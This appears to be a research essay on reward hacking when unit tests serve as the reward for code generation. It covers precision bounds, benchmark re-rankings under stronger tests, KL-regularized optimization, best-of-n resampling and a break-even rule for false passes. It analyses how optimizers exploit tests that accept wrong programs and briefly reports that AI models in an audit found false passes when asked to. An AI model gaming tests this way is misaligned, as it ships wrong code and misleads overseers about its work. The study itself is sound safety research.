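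For example, suppose precision lies between a = 0.60 and b = 0.75, so b/a = 1.25. A policy with a pass rate of 0.40 is correct with probability at most 0.30. A policy with a pass rate of 0.50 is correct with probability at least 0.30, so it is at least as good. But a policy with a pass rate of 0.45 could be correct with probability as low as 0.27, so it could be worse than the first policy despite its higher pass rate.

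The rule becomes less useful as pass rates approach 1, because they have less room to grow. With the same precisions, no policy can be 1.25 times as likely to pass as one with a pass rate above 0.80. Above that rate, no increase guarantees that the higher-scoring policy is at least as good.

Policies that always pass the tests all get the same score, so the pass rate gives no information about their correctness, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A reward that gives every policy in a set the same score is called trivial, and it is unhackable on that set by definition, because "unhackable" means only that a higher score never accompanies a worse policy.

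### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues count two rewards as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever produce either policy. They call this definition "strict, arguably too strict", and stress that meeting it shows only that hacking is possible, not that it will happen.

Their main concern is that the definition treats two kinds of policy alike. A policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward is dangerous because optimization may find it. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually harmless if it is complex, because optimization is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. Simple policies of the second kind are more worrying because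 they may appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy before further optimization lowers the true reward.

One-sided tests partly address this concern. They pass every correct program, so a policy's pass rate is at least as high as its rate of correct programs, and an excellent policy can't score low. Even when a worse policy scores higher, anyone optimizing against the tests can still notice the better one. If the tests could also reject correct programs, a policy could be correct every time and have a pass rate of 0.

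One of two weaker definitions that Skalse and colleagues suggest for future work would count a reversal only if the two policies' true rewards differ by more than some threshold. This doesn't help if the comparison covers all policies, because a policy that is correct 99% of the time and fails the tests otherwise scores lower than one that always writes wrong programs that pass. The threshold is more useful when precision varies little. If precision lies between a and b, a policy with a higher pass rate can still be worse, but by less than b − a. In the example with precisions of 0.60 and 0.75, any reversal would be smaller than 15 percentage points.

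The other definition would measure how many pairs of policies the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The result depends heavily on which policies we assume are likely to occur. For deterministic policies on two tasks, 2 of 36 pairs are reversed, or about 6%. With many tasks, and each of the three outcomes equally likely on every task, the share approaches one third. Real models tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so the share among them has to be measured.

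### Rankings that changed under stronger tests

Researchers can't observe a coding system's correctness directly, but they can add tests to a benchmark and see whether the ranking of systems changes. If the larger suite includes the original tests, the original tests are one-sided relative to it, like the public tests of programming puzzles, because they never reject a program that the larger suite accepts. The share of a system's passing programs that also pass the new tests estimates its precision, meaning the share that are correct. This estimate will be too high if the new tests still miss errors, and too low if they reject correct programs.

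Three projects found reversals in this way. The table gives one pair of systems from each.

| Benchmark and added tests | System | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Share of passes that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, EvalPlus | ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 87% |
| | Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Lite, UTBoost | Gru | 35.7% | 33.0% | 93% |
| | Isoform | 35.0% | 33.3% | 95% |
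| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS | TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 77% |
| | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 86% |

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applied EvalPlus, the earliest of the three, to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. ChatGPT generated difficult inputs, and a program altered these to produce many more. This raised the average number of tests per function from under 10 to 764. To avoid rejecting correct programs, the researchers specified which inputs were valid for about half of the tasks and corrected the benchmark's reference solutions, more than a tenth of which were wrong.

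When each model gave its single most likely answer, ChatGPT passed the original tests on 120 functions and Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, passed on 117. The new tests rejected 16 of ChatGPT's programs but only 7 of Phind-CodeLlama's, which put the open model ahead by 110 to 104. The researchers called this "mis-ranking". But this reversal depended on how they obtained the programs. When they sampled many programs per function and averaged the results, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%.

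*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues. Two authors reviewed each case in which a system's patch and the reference fix gave different results. Scores changed much less than on HumanEval, but 18 of 44 ranks changed on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led an agent called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent then lost credit for seven patches and devlo for three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

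Some of these changes came from correcting the software that read the benchmark's test logs, not from new tests. The software had often misread test names, so it counted some failing patches as passes. Of the 169 patches on Verified that lost their passing status, the corrected log reader caught 79 and the new tests caught 92, with a small overlap. Both groups were false passes in the benchmark as it ran, but more thorough tests would have prevented only the second.

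### How far the SWE-ABS tests reordered the top thirty

The largest changes appear in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that each fix affected but the original tests did not run. It then wrote subtly wrong variants of the reference fix that still passed the tests, and added tests to reject them. One original test checked that a database password reached another program, but only with a text password. The new test also used a non-text password, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed it.

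The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified, and about a fifth failed. Every agent's rank changed. The leader, a version of TRAE, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, while the agent that had been second took the lead with 65.4%.

The precision rule does not guarantee the order of any two of the thirty agents in the published scores, not even the first and the last. The share of passing patches that survived ranged from 74% for one agent to 86% for another, a ratio of 1.16, but the highest original score was only 1.12 times the lowest.

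The two suites rank 69 of the 435 pairs of agents (16%) in strictly opposite orders, which is roughly the kind of reversal the weaker definitions describe. Most of these reversals are small, and only one of these pairs, TRAE and Sonar in the table, differs by more than five percentage points on the stronger tests. TRAE passed 376 tasks on the original tests and Sonar passed 375, but 290 of TRAE's patches passed the stronger tests, compared with 321 of Sonar's.

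Part of this reordering could come from new tests that reject correct patches. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that required details of the reference fix. In one task, the only requirement in the issue was that the testing tool pytest stop crashing when it displayed certain data. The reference fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required this length. The researchers corrected such tests before computing the final scores. When they instead left out the new tests for these 53 tasks, 25 of the 30 ranks still changed, so those tests don't explain most of the reordering.

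Chance is a more serious concern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined whether the original SWE-bench Verified scores were precise enough to rank the top thirty agents. For each pair of neighbors in the ranking, they took the tasks that only one of the two had solved and tested whether the split between the agents was more uneven than chance would explain. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. Typically, neighbors had different results on about 60 tasks, but their total scores differed by only one task. A different selection of tasks could therefore easily swap neighbors, even if the tests were perfect.

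By this standard, few of the reversals are convincing individually. TRAE's one-task lead over Sonar on the original tests is no evidence that it was better. Sonar's 31-task lead on the stronger tests would be significant unless the two agents' results differed on more than about 230 tasks, but this pair is also the most extreme of 435. The reversal with the clearest leads on both sets of tests is between the same version of TRAE and another agent, OpenHands running GPT-5. TRAE was 17 tasks ahead on the original tests and 16 behind on the stronger ones. Both gaps are close to the smallest that such a comparison can detect.

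There is stronger evidence that the agents differ in precision. If all thirty had the same precision, and each passing patch had the same independent chance of surviving, the scores would be spread this widely less than 1% of the time. Differences in precision make it possible for a worse agent to score higher, so small gaps in the original scores are a poor guide to which agent is better.

The stronger suite is still an approximation. Yao and colleagues point out that UTBoost and SWE-ABS fix their tests for each task in advance, so they can catch only failures anticipated when the tests were written. Some of the patches that pass the stronger suite are probably wrong too, and an even stronger suite could change the ranking again.

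Large differences in score predicted the order of models on the stronger tests much more reliably. SWE-ABS also tested 29 models whose only tool was a command line, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. The stronger tests reversed the order of only 9 of the 406 pairs (2%), all with original scores within 1.8 percentage points of each other. These models kept between 66% and 79% of their original scores, so any model among them that originally scored at least 1.21 times as high as another was guaranteed to score at least as high on the stronger tests.

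## What happens to correctness as the tests are optimized harder?

If an optimizer raises the pass rate while staying as close as it can to the base policy, correctness rises steadily, with no Goodhart drop, and levels off at the base policy's precision, the share of its passing programs that are correct. The two rewards are still hackable, but this kind of optimizer never moves toward the policies that would lower correctness. This result holds only if every passing program earns the same reward. A small bonus that favors false passes, such as one for short programs, can eventually drive correctness to zero.

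### Reweighting the base policy

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that test reward alone does not determine which policy optimization produces, because every policy that always passes the tests earns the maximum reward.

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which settles the choice. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base policy π₀, it is the sum over all programs y of

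π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favors programs that π₀ rarely writes. The optimizer then maximizes

J_test − KL / β.

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the optimizer favors the test reward over staying near the base policy, so the test reward dominates when β is large.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with calculus. Raising the probability of program y changes the objective at the rate

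r(y) − (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) / β,

where r(y) is the program's reward. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every program. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a program with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. So ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) equals β × r(y) plus a constant, which gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z.

The optimizer multiplies each program's base probability by exp(β × reward), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

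With a test reward of 0 or 1, the multiplier is exp(β) for programs that pass and 1 for programs that fail. Suppose a base policy writes a correct program with probability 0.2, a wrong program that passes with probability 0.1, and a wrong program that fails with probability 0.7. If exp(β) is 10 (β ≈ 2.3), multiplying these probabilities gives 2, 1 and 0.7. Dividing by their sum, 3.7, gives the new probabilities, 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19.

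### The plateau

Correctness in this example rises from 0.20 to 0.54, and the false-pass rate rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Correct programs are still twice as common as false passes, because both gained by the same factor. Precision therefore stays at its base value s, which is two thirds here, and at every β

J_true = s × J_test.

The pass rate rises toward 1 as β grows, so correctness rises toward s and never falls. Dymetman proves that the limit is the base policy restricted to passing programs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This policy is the closest to the base of all the policies that always pass.

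The distance from the base policy also has a ceiling of −ln p, where p is the base pass rate. In the example, the ceiling is 1.20, and the policy with exp(β) = 10 is at a distance of 0.56. Moving beyond the ceiling gains no more test reward.

Best-of-n sampling reaches the same limit without training. The model writes n programs, and the developer submits a random one of those that pass, or any of them if none pass. At least one program passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and if one does, the submitted program is correct with probability s. In the example, correctness is 0.51 at n = 4 and 0.66 at n = 16. For a single task, best-of-n sampling gives exactly the same policies as reweighting, and n = 4 corresponds to a β of about 2.0. Neither calculation includes the harm from shipping wrong code.

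Across many tasks, average correctness still never falls, but overall precision can. Suppose a model passes an easy task with probability 0.8, and 90% of those passes are correct. It passes a hard task with probability 0.1, and only 20% of those passes are correct. Overall precision starts at 82%, because most passes come from the easy task. When the model always passes both tasks, precision falls to 55%, but average correctness rises from 0.37 to 0.55. A drop in precision in an audit therefore doesn't prove that optimization has made the model worse.

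Real language models may not be able to reach the ideal policy. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes strings of three symbols, with three possible values each. The check accepts the 9 of 27 possible strings whose first and last symbols match. But the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't both match the ends and keep the original variety. At β = 10, it writes the same string 97% of the time.

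Dymetman's example has no false passes, but a similar collapse would matter for code. If a model writes only one passing program for a task, its correctness on that task is 1 or 0, and these values need not average to s across tasks. Gradient ascent can also follow a different path from exact reweighting.

### Correlation between the two rewards

Reweighting makes a program more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below. Correct programs all earn a test reward of 1, which is never below average, so their total probability can't fall. Correctness grows with β at the rate J_true × (1 − J_test).

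This rate is the covariance of the two rewards, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. With one-sided tests, the product is 1 only for correct programs. If c is the base policy's correctness, the covariance under the base policy is therefore c − cp, or c(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviations of the two rewards, √(c(1 − c)) and √(p(1 − p)), gives their correlation:

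√( c(1 − p) / (p(1 − c)) ).

The correlation is about 0.76 in the example. It is never negative, but it is undefined if one of the rewards does not vary. The same formula applies to each later policy, using that policy's own values of c and p. At exp(β) = 10, the correlation has fallen to 0.52, and it approaches 0 as the pass rate approaches 1. Correctness therefore levels off but does not fall.

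Tests that reject correct programs can make the correlation between passing and correctness negative. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, but only a fifth of the correct ones pass, while two fifths of the wrong ones do. The policy's pass rate is 0.3. Selecting for passing then lowers correctness right from the start, and correctness falls from one half toward a limit of one third.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure, the angle between two rewards. It treats each reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, and removes the part that can't affect how the reward ranks policies. For a single choice among programs, this means subtracting the average. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation between the two rewards under a policy that writes every program equally often. With ten programs,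 of which two are correct, one is a false pass and seven are rejected, the angle is about 40 degrees.

An angle below 90 degrees usually means that optimizing the proxy raises the true reward at first, but the true reward can still fall later. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. They made proxies by blending a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

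That figure does not estimate how often one-sided tests cause drops, because the random rewards were not nested. The behavior with the highest true reward did not necessarily earn the highest proxy reward, whereas correct programs always earn the highest test reward.

In their geometric explanation, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer that climbs as steeply as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along that face in a new direction that may lead away from the true reward. With a 0/1 test reward, the optimizer ends up on the face where every policy has a pass rate of 1. The test reward is constant on that face, so it doesn't push the optimizer to slide in any direction.

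### Drops with learned rewards and heavy-tailed errors

Many of the best-known cases of true quality falling as a proxy is optimized harder involve reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and give each answer a graded score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold reward rose and then fell as optimization increased, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

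For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward closely followed d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaked at d = a / (2b) and returned to zero at twice that value. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

An optimizer can go much further with graded scores than with a 0/1 reward. Among 60,000 answers, one usually scores slightly higher than the rest, and this may be because of an error in the reward model. With 60,000 answers, the KL divergence was about 10. In the coding example it can never exceed 1.20, because a program that passes the tests can't score any higher.

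More data can raise the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for best-of-n and for the exponential reweighting described above.

Correctness can still fall when the true reward is only 0 or 1, if the proxy reward takes a range of values. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports an example with standard best-of-n, which samples n answers and picks the one with the highest learned score. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems where each answer is either right or wrong, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew.

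Rare but very large errors in the reward can do even more damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then raise its average reward by a fixed amount c by producing rewards above a huge threshold t with probability of only about c / t. As t grows, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy shrinks toward zero, so a penalty on that divergence no longer limits the optimizer. If the huge rewards come from errors, the policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base policy.

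*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

A 0/1 test reward can't have heavy tails, because its error for any program is either 0 or 1. This rules out the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it doesn't prove that correctness will rise. Their positive results assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and one-sided tests violate this because the error can be 1 only when the true reward is 0. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value, but strong selection still removes all of the gain.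 The plateau therefore depends on both the bounded reward and how the tests score correct programs.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can fail. Tests that accept some wrong programs but never reject correct ones remove only the extremal variant, and only if all passing programs score the same.

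**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Gao and colleagues show that, in a simple model with independent, normally distributed noise, each point of proxy reward brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward. The plateau has the same form, since each point of pass rate brings s points of correctness. This loss remains even when the tests never reject correct programs.

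**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy takes extreme values and its usual relationship with the goal breaks down. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed accurately in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm. Gao and colleagues think this variant mainly caused the drops in their experiments. A 0/1 test reward has no such extremes, because the base policy already writes programs with the highest possible score. These include all its correct programs, since the tests never reject a correct one. Reweighting by this reward therefore leaves the relative proportions of passing programs unchanged. This protection is weaker if the optimizer finds passing programs of a kind that the base policy almost never wrote.

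**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone intervenes in a way that changes the proxy without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades. Similarly, if developers put the tests' expected outputs in the prompt, the model could pass more often by copying them, without getting better at programming. This can happen even when the tests accept every correct program.

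**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. For example, a programmer paid for each passing program might write lookup tables. With one-sided tests, such an agent can't get a correct program rejected, but it can still exploit any false pass it finds. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models in their experiments to be capable of adversarial strategies. But the AI models in Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified found false passes on many tasks when asked to.

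### A bonus that breaks the plateau

Developers may want programs to be short as well as correct. In the median example, a program that computes the mean is shorter than one that sorts the list and finds the middle. Suppose a bonus for brevity raises the reward for false passes to 1.1, while correct programs still get 1 and rejected programs get 0. Every program's proxy reward is still at least as high as its true reward.

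Reweighting now multiplies the probability of false passes by exp(1.1β) and the probability of correct programs by exp(β). The table shows the effect on the same base policy as before.

| β | Correctness without bonus | Correctness with bonus | False-pass rate with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
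| 20 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At first, the optimizer mostly replaces rejected programs with passing ones, so correctness rises. Once few rejected programs remain, it mostly replaces correct programs with wrong ones that pass. Correctness peaks near 0.55 at a β of about 4 and then tends to 0, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues use this rise and fall to illustrate reward hacking.

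The bonus barely changes the angle between the two rewards, which goes from about 40 degrees to 43 with ten equally likely programs. But among policies that always pass, the bonus leads the optimizer to the wrong program that passes the tests.

The plateau therefore depends on equal rewards for all passing programs as well as on tests that never reject correct ones. Correctness cannot drop under reweighting if every correct program earns the maximum reward. Partial credit for passing some of the tests meets this condition, because correct programs pass all of them. A bonus for speed or style may violate it by letting a wrong program earn more than a correct one.

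The final level of correctness depends on which programs earn the highest reward. If a quarter of the correct programs were also short enough for the bonus, the base policy would have a 0.05 probability of writing a correct program that earns the bonus and a 0.10 probability of writing a false pass. Correctness would then approach one third as optimization increased.

Best-of-n is even more sensitive to a bonus, because even a tiny one decides which passing program is submitted. Suppose the developer submits the shortest passing program, and false passes are always shorter than correct programs. The submitted program is correct only if the n programs include a correct one and no false pass, which has probability 0.9^n − 0.7^n. This peaks at 0.42 when n is 5 and falls to 0.18 at n = 16, where a random choice among passing programs would give 0.66.

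Under reweighting, a small bonus does more harm when the base model is weak, because reaching a high pass rate then takes a larger β. Without the bonus, raising the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.96 takes a β of about 4.0. At that β, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of false passes to correct programs by about 1.5. Starting from a pass rate of 0.01 instead takes a β of about 7.8, where the same bonus multiplies the ratio by about 2.2.

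In principle, developers could stop at the peak, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold. In the example, correctness rises while the average reward, including the bonus, is below 1, and falls once it is above 1. But developers could use this rule only if they knew that correct programs never earn the bonus. Karwowski and colleagues propose a more general stopping rule, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It prevented every drop in their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

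Making false passes rarer delays the problem, but much less than proportionally. With a bonus of 0.1 and initially one false pass for every two correct programs, the two become equally common at a β of about 7. Starting with one for every thousand correct programs makes false passes 500 times as rare relative to correct programs, but only raises this β about tenfold, to 69.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar model, in which an automated judge slightly overrates some rare bad outputs. The judge looks accurate on the base model's samples because they seldom include the outputs it overrates, but strong optimization makes those outputs dominate. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on the base model's outputs didn't fix the problem, but using labels on outputs that an optimized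 model might favor reduced it.

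## When does sampling until the tests pass stop paying?

Sampling until the tests pass stops being worthwhile when too few of the programs that pass only after many attempts are correct. Best-of-n sampling raises correctness to a plateau if a wrong program counts as no worse than no program. If a hidden bug does harm, the best number of attempts is often small, even ignoring the compute that extra attempts use.

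### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer samples up to n programs for a task and ships the first one that passes, if any. Let the true reward be 1 for shipping a correct program, −k for shipping a false pass, and 0 for shipping nothing, where k is the harm from a false pass relative to the benefit of a correct program. It might be below 1 for a throwaway script and far above 1 for software that has to withstand attacks. The test reward is still never below the true reward.

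A passing program is correct with probability s, the precision, so shipping it is worth s − k(1 − s) on average. This is positive only if

s > k / (1 + k).

The required precision is 50% when k is 1, 80% when k is 4, and 91% when k is 10. Developers can estimate s by auditing some of the passing programs.

The average true reward is now J_true − kF, which equals J_test − (1 + k)F. Replacing a rejected program with a false pass used to leave the true reward unchanged, but now lowers it by k. A Goodhart drop is therefore possible even when every passing program earns the same test reward and the optimizer is exact.

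For a single task, the average value still doesn't peak at some intermediate number of attempts. If the model writes a correct program with probability c and a false pass with probability f, at least one of n programs passes with probability 1 − (1 − c − f)^n. The average value is this probability times s − k(1 − s), which depends on the precision s but not on n. Each extra attempt therefore helps if precision is above the break-even level and hurts if it is below, so the developer does best either to keep sampling until something passes or not to start.

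### Two tasks and a peak at three attempts

A peak appears when developers set the same limit for tasks of different difficulty. In this example, k is 1. On task A, the model writes a correct program with probability 0.50 and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability 0.02. On task B, those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.09. The table gives averages over the two tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program shipped | False pass shipped | Average value |
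|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.055 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.139 | 0.302 |
| 8 | 0.508 | 0.275 | 0.232 |
| 16 | 0.522 | 0.386 | 0.136 |
| no limit | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.062 |

The developer ships more correct programs with each row, but from the third row on, false passes increase faster. Task A usually gets a passing program within two or three attempts, so most later attempts go to task B, where nine of every ten passing programs are wrong.

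The break-even rule applies to each attempt separately. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 82% are correct. The share falls to 61% on the third attempt, 48% on the fourth and 15% on the eighth. With k = 1, the developer needs this share to be at least 50%, so the fourth attempt loses value. At k = 4 only the first attempt is worthwhile, and at k = 10 none is.

The overall precision of shipped programs is a poor guide to when to stop sampling. After three attempts it is 76%, well above the required 50%, but a fourth attempt would lower the average value. If the developer could tell the tasks apart, sampling without limit on A and never attempting B would raise the average value to 0.46.

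Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker had accepted one answer and rejected another, then asked human experts to judge a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models acting as judges found far fewer errors, but the share they rejected also rose with the number of attempts.

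### The 2024 experiments on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on correctness and the effect of costs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the EvalPlus tests to check which of those were correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from most models.

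Weaker models had lower precision. In one of their false passes, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

Resampling can't raise a model's accuracy above its precision, the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a weaker model's precision is 80% and a stronger model is correct on 85% of single attempts, the weaker model can't catch up however many programs it writes. Several models in the experiments couldn't catch up with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, for this reason. If the EvalPlus suites also miss errors, the true limits are even lower.

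The original tests became one-sided only after the researchers left out 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the EvalPlus tests but failed the original ones. They report that including these tasks would not have changed the results significantly. They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which the EvalPlus tests rejected every program that had passed the original tests, mostly because of a fault in how the EvalPlus tests compared large numbers.

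Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each HumanEval task's 200 programs 1,000 times and computed the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts. They set k to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and subtracted nothing from the reward for computation. At k = 4, the limit with the highest average reward was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

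Stroebl and colleagues explain the early peak by the spread of task difficulty. Models solved most tasks either nearly always or rarely, much like tasks A and B. In a simplified version of their data for Llama 3.1 8B, the model writes a correct program with probability 0.87 on 58% of tasks and with probability 0.13 on the rest. On both kinds of task, a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests, so precision is 96% on the easy tasks but only 37% on the hard ones. The best limit on attempts is two at k = 1, one at k = 2, and zero once k exceeds about 5. When they fitted this kind of model to all their systems, the best limit at k = 10 was zero for almost every one.

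The peak came later for some models than for others. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false passes grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when the penalty for a false pass was low. The researchers could not explain the difference. A limit chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same tasks and tests.

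### The checker's error curve

Test suites give only a pass or a fail, but other checkers, such as language models that rate answers, produce scores. Developers can choose the threshold score for accepting an answer. At each threshold, the checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share u of wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against u over all thresholds.

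Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that on any single question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on this curve and on c, the model's accuracy before resampling. If the developer samples until the checker accepts an answer, the accuracy is

tc / (tc + u(1 − c)),

and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the denominator. Combining this with the break-even rule, accepting an answer pays only if t / u is greater than k(1 − c) / c.

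One-sided tests accept every correct program, so t = 1. On task A they accept 4% of wrong programs, so t / u is 25, and at k = 1 it only has to exceed 1. On task B they accept about 9% of wrong programs, so t / u is 11, but it would have to exceed 99. The tests accept wrong programs only about twice as often on B, so nearly all of the difference between the tasks comes from how rarely the model writes a correct program on B.

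Dorner and colleagues also compare sampling until acceptance with best-of-n, which always draws n answers. Under mild conditions, sampling until acceptance is at least as accurate for the same average number of attempts. On task A, it takes 1.9 attempts on average and yields a correct program 96% of the time, whereas always drawing two programs yields a correct one 74% of the time. Both methods approach the same accuracy as computation grows. But sampling until acceptance has no built-in limit on attempts. On task B, it takes ten attempts on average and ends in a false pass 90% of the time.

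Developers can't tell from early results where that limit lies. Accuracy after a few attempts depends on how the checker scores the answers it ranks low, while accuracy after many depends on its errors among the answers it ranks highest. When a small model answered the school math questions in GSM8K, two checkers of different sizes gave the same accuracy at first, but their accuracy diverged as the number of attempts grew. A developer who extrapolates from rising accuracy over the first few attempts may therefore overestimate the gain from more.

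These results concern accuracy on a single question and don't penalize accepting a wrong answer. For a pass/fail suite, they therefore imply that accuracy levels off as samples are added, as described earlier, rather than peaking and then falling.

Developers can raise precision by adding a stricter check, but this may also hold back correct programs. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) reports this trade-off for automated bug fixing, where a language model selects which patches to show people. When the system had produced one successful patch, a simple yes-or-no check let it through 54% of the time. Requiring a score in the top quarter reduced this to 36%, and requiring the top tenth reduced it to 16%. Such a filter is worth adding only if k times the number of false passes it holds back exceeds the number of correct programs it holds back.

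### Dividing attempts among tasks and models

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) turns the theory into a planning method called SPLIT. Developers first collect a pilot sample, usually 8 to 64 answers per task, on tasks where they know which answers are correct. SPLIT uses this sample to estimate how task difficulty varies, how often the checker errs, and whether different models fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success of each plan that fits the budget and chooses the best.

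Differences in difficulty between problems greatly affect these predictions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition math problems on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar also tested SPLIT on CodeContests, using the public tests as the checker and the full test suites as the ground truth. On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT's plans scored 0.62 percentage points below the best plan in hindsight. Always using the strongest model scored 0.94 points below, which was not a significant difference. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost scored 3.74 points below.

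A simpler way to reduce computation was to stop at the first program that passed. Under a pass/fail suite, a second passing program is no more likely to be correct than the first, so sampling further can't improve the choice. Stopping early used 5% to 25% less computation with about the same success. Moving the saved attempts to unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points on average.

SPLIT counts an unsolved task and a false pass as equally bad, which amounts to setting k to 0. This can change the decision about whether to filter patches. On SWE-bench Verified, when an agent made one attempt per issue, filtering its patches with a language model lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so SPLIT uses no filter for a single attempt. But the filter also held back wrong patches, and at k = 1 it would be worth using if it did so on more than 7.4% of the issues.

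Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to choose which unsolved task to attempt next. With a reliable checker, weak models solved more problems when the developer used a related model's past results to favor promising tasks. For Pythia-1.4B, a small model that solves about 1% of competition math problems on a single attempt, this raised the share of problems solved by 11.1 percentage points over taking the unsolved tasks in turn, with a budget of 16 attempts per problem.

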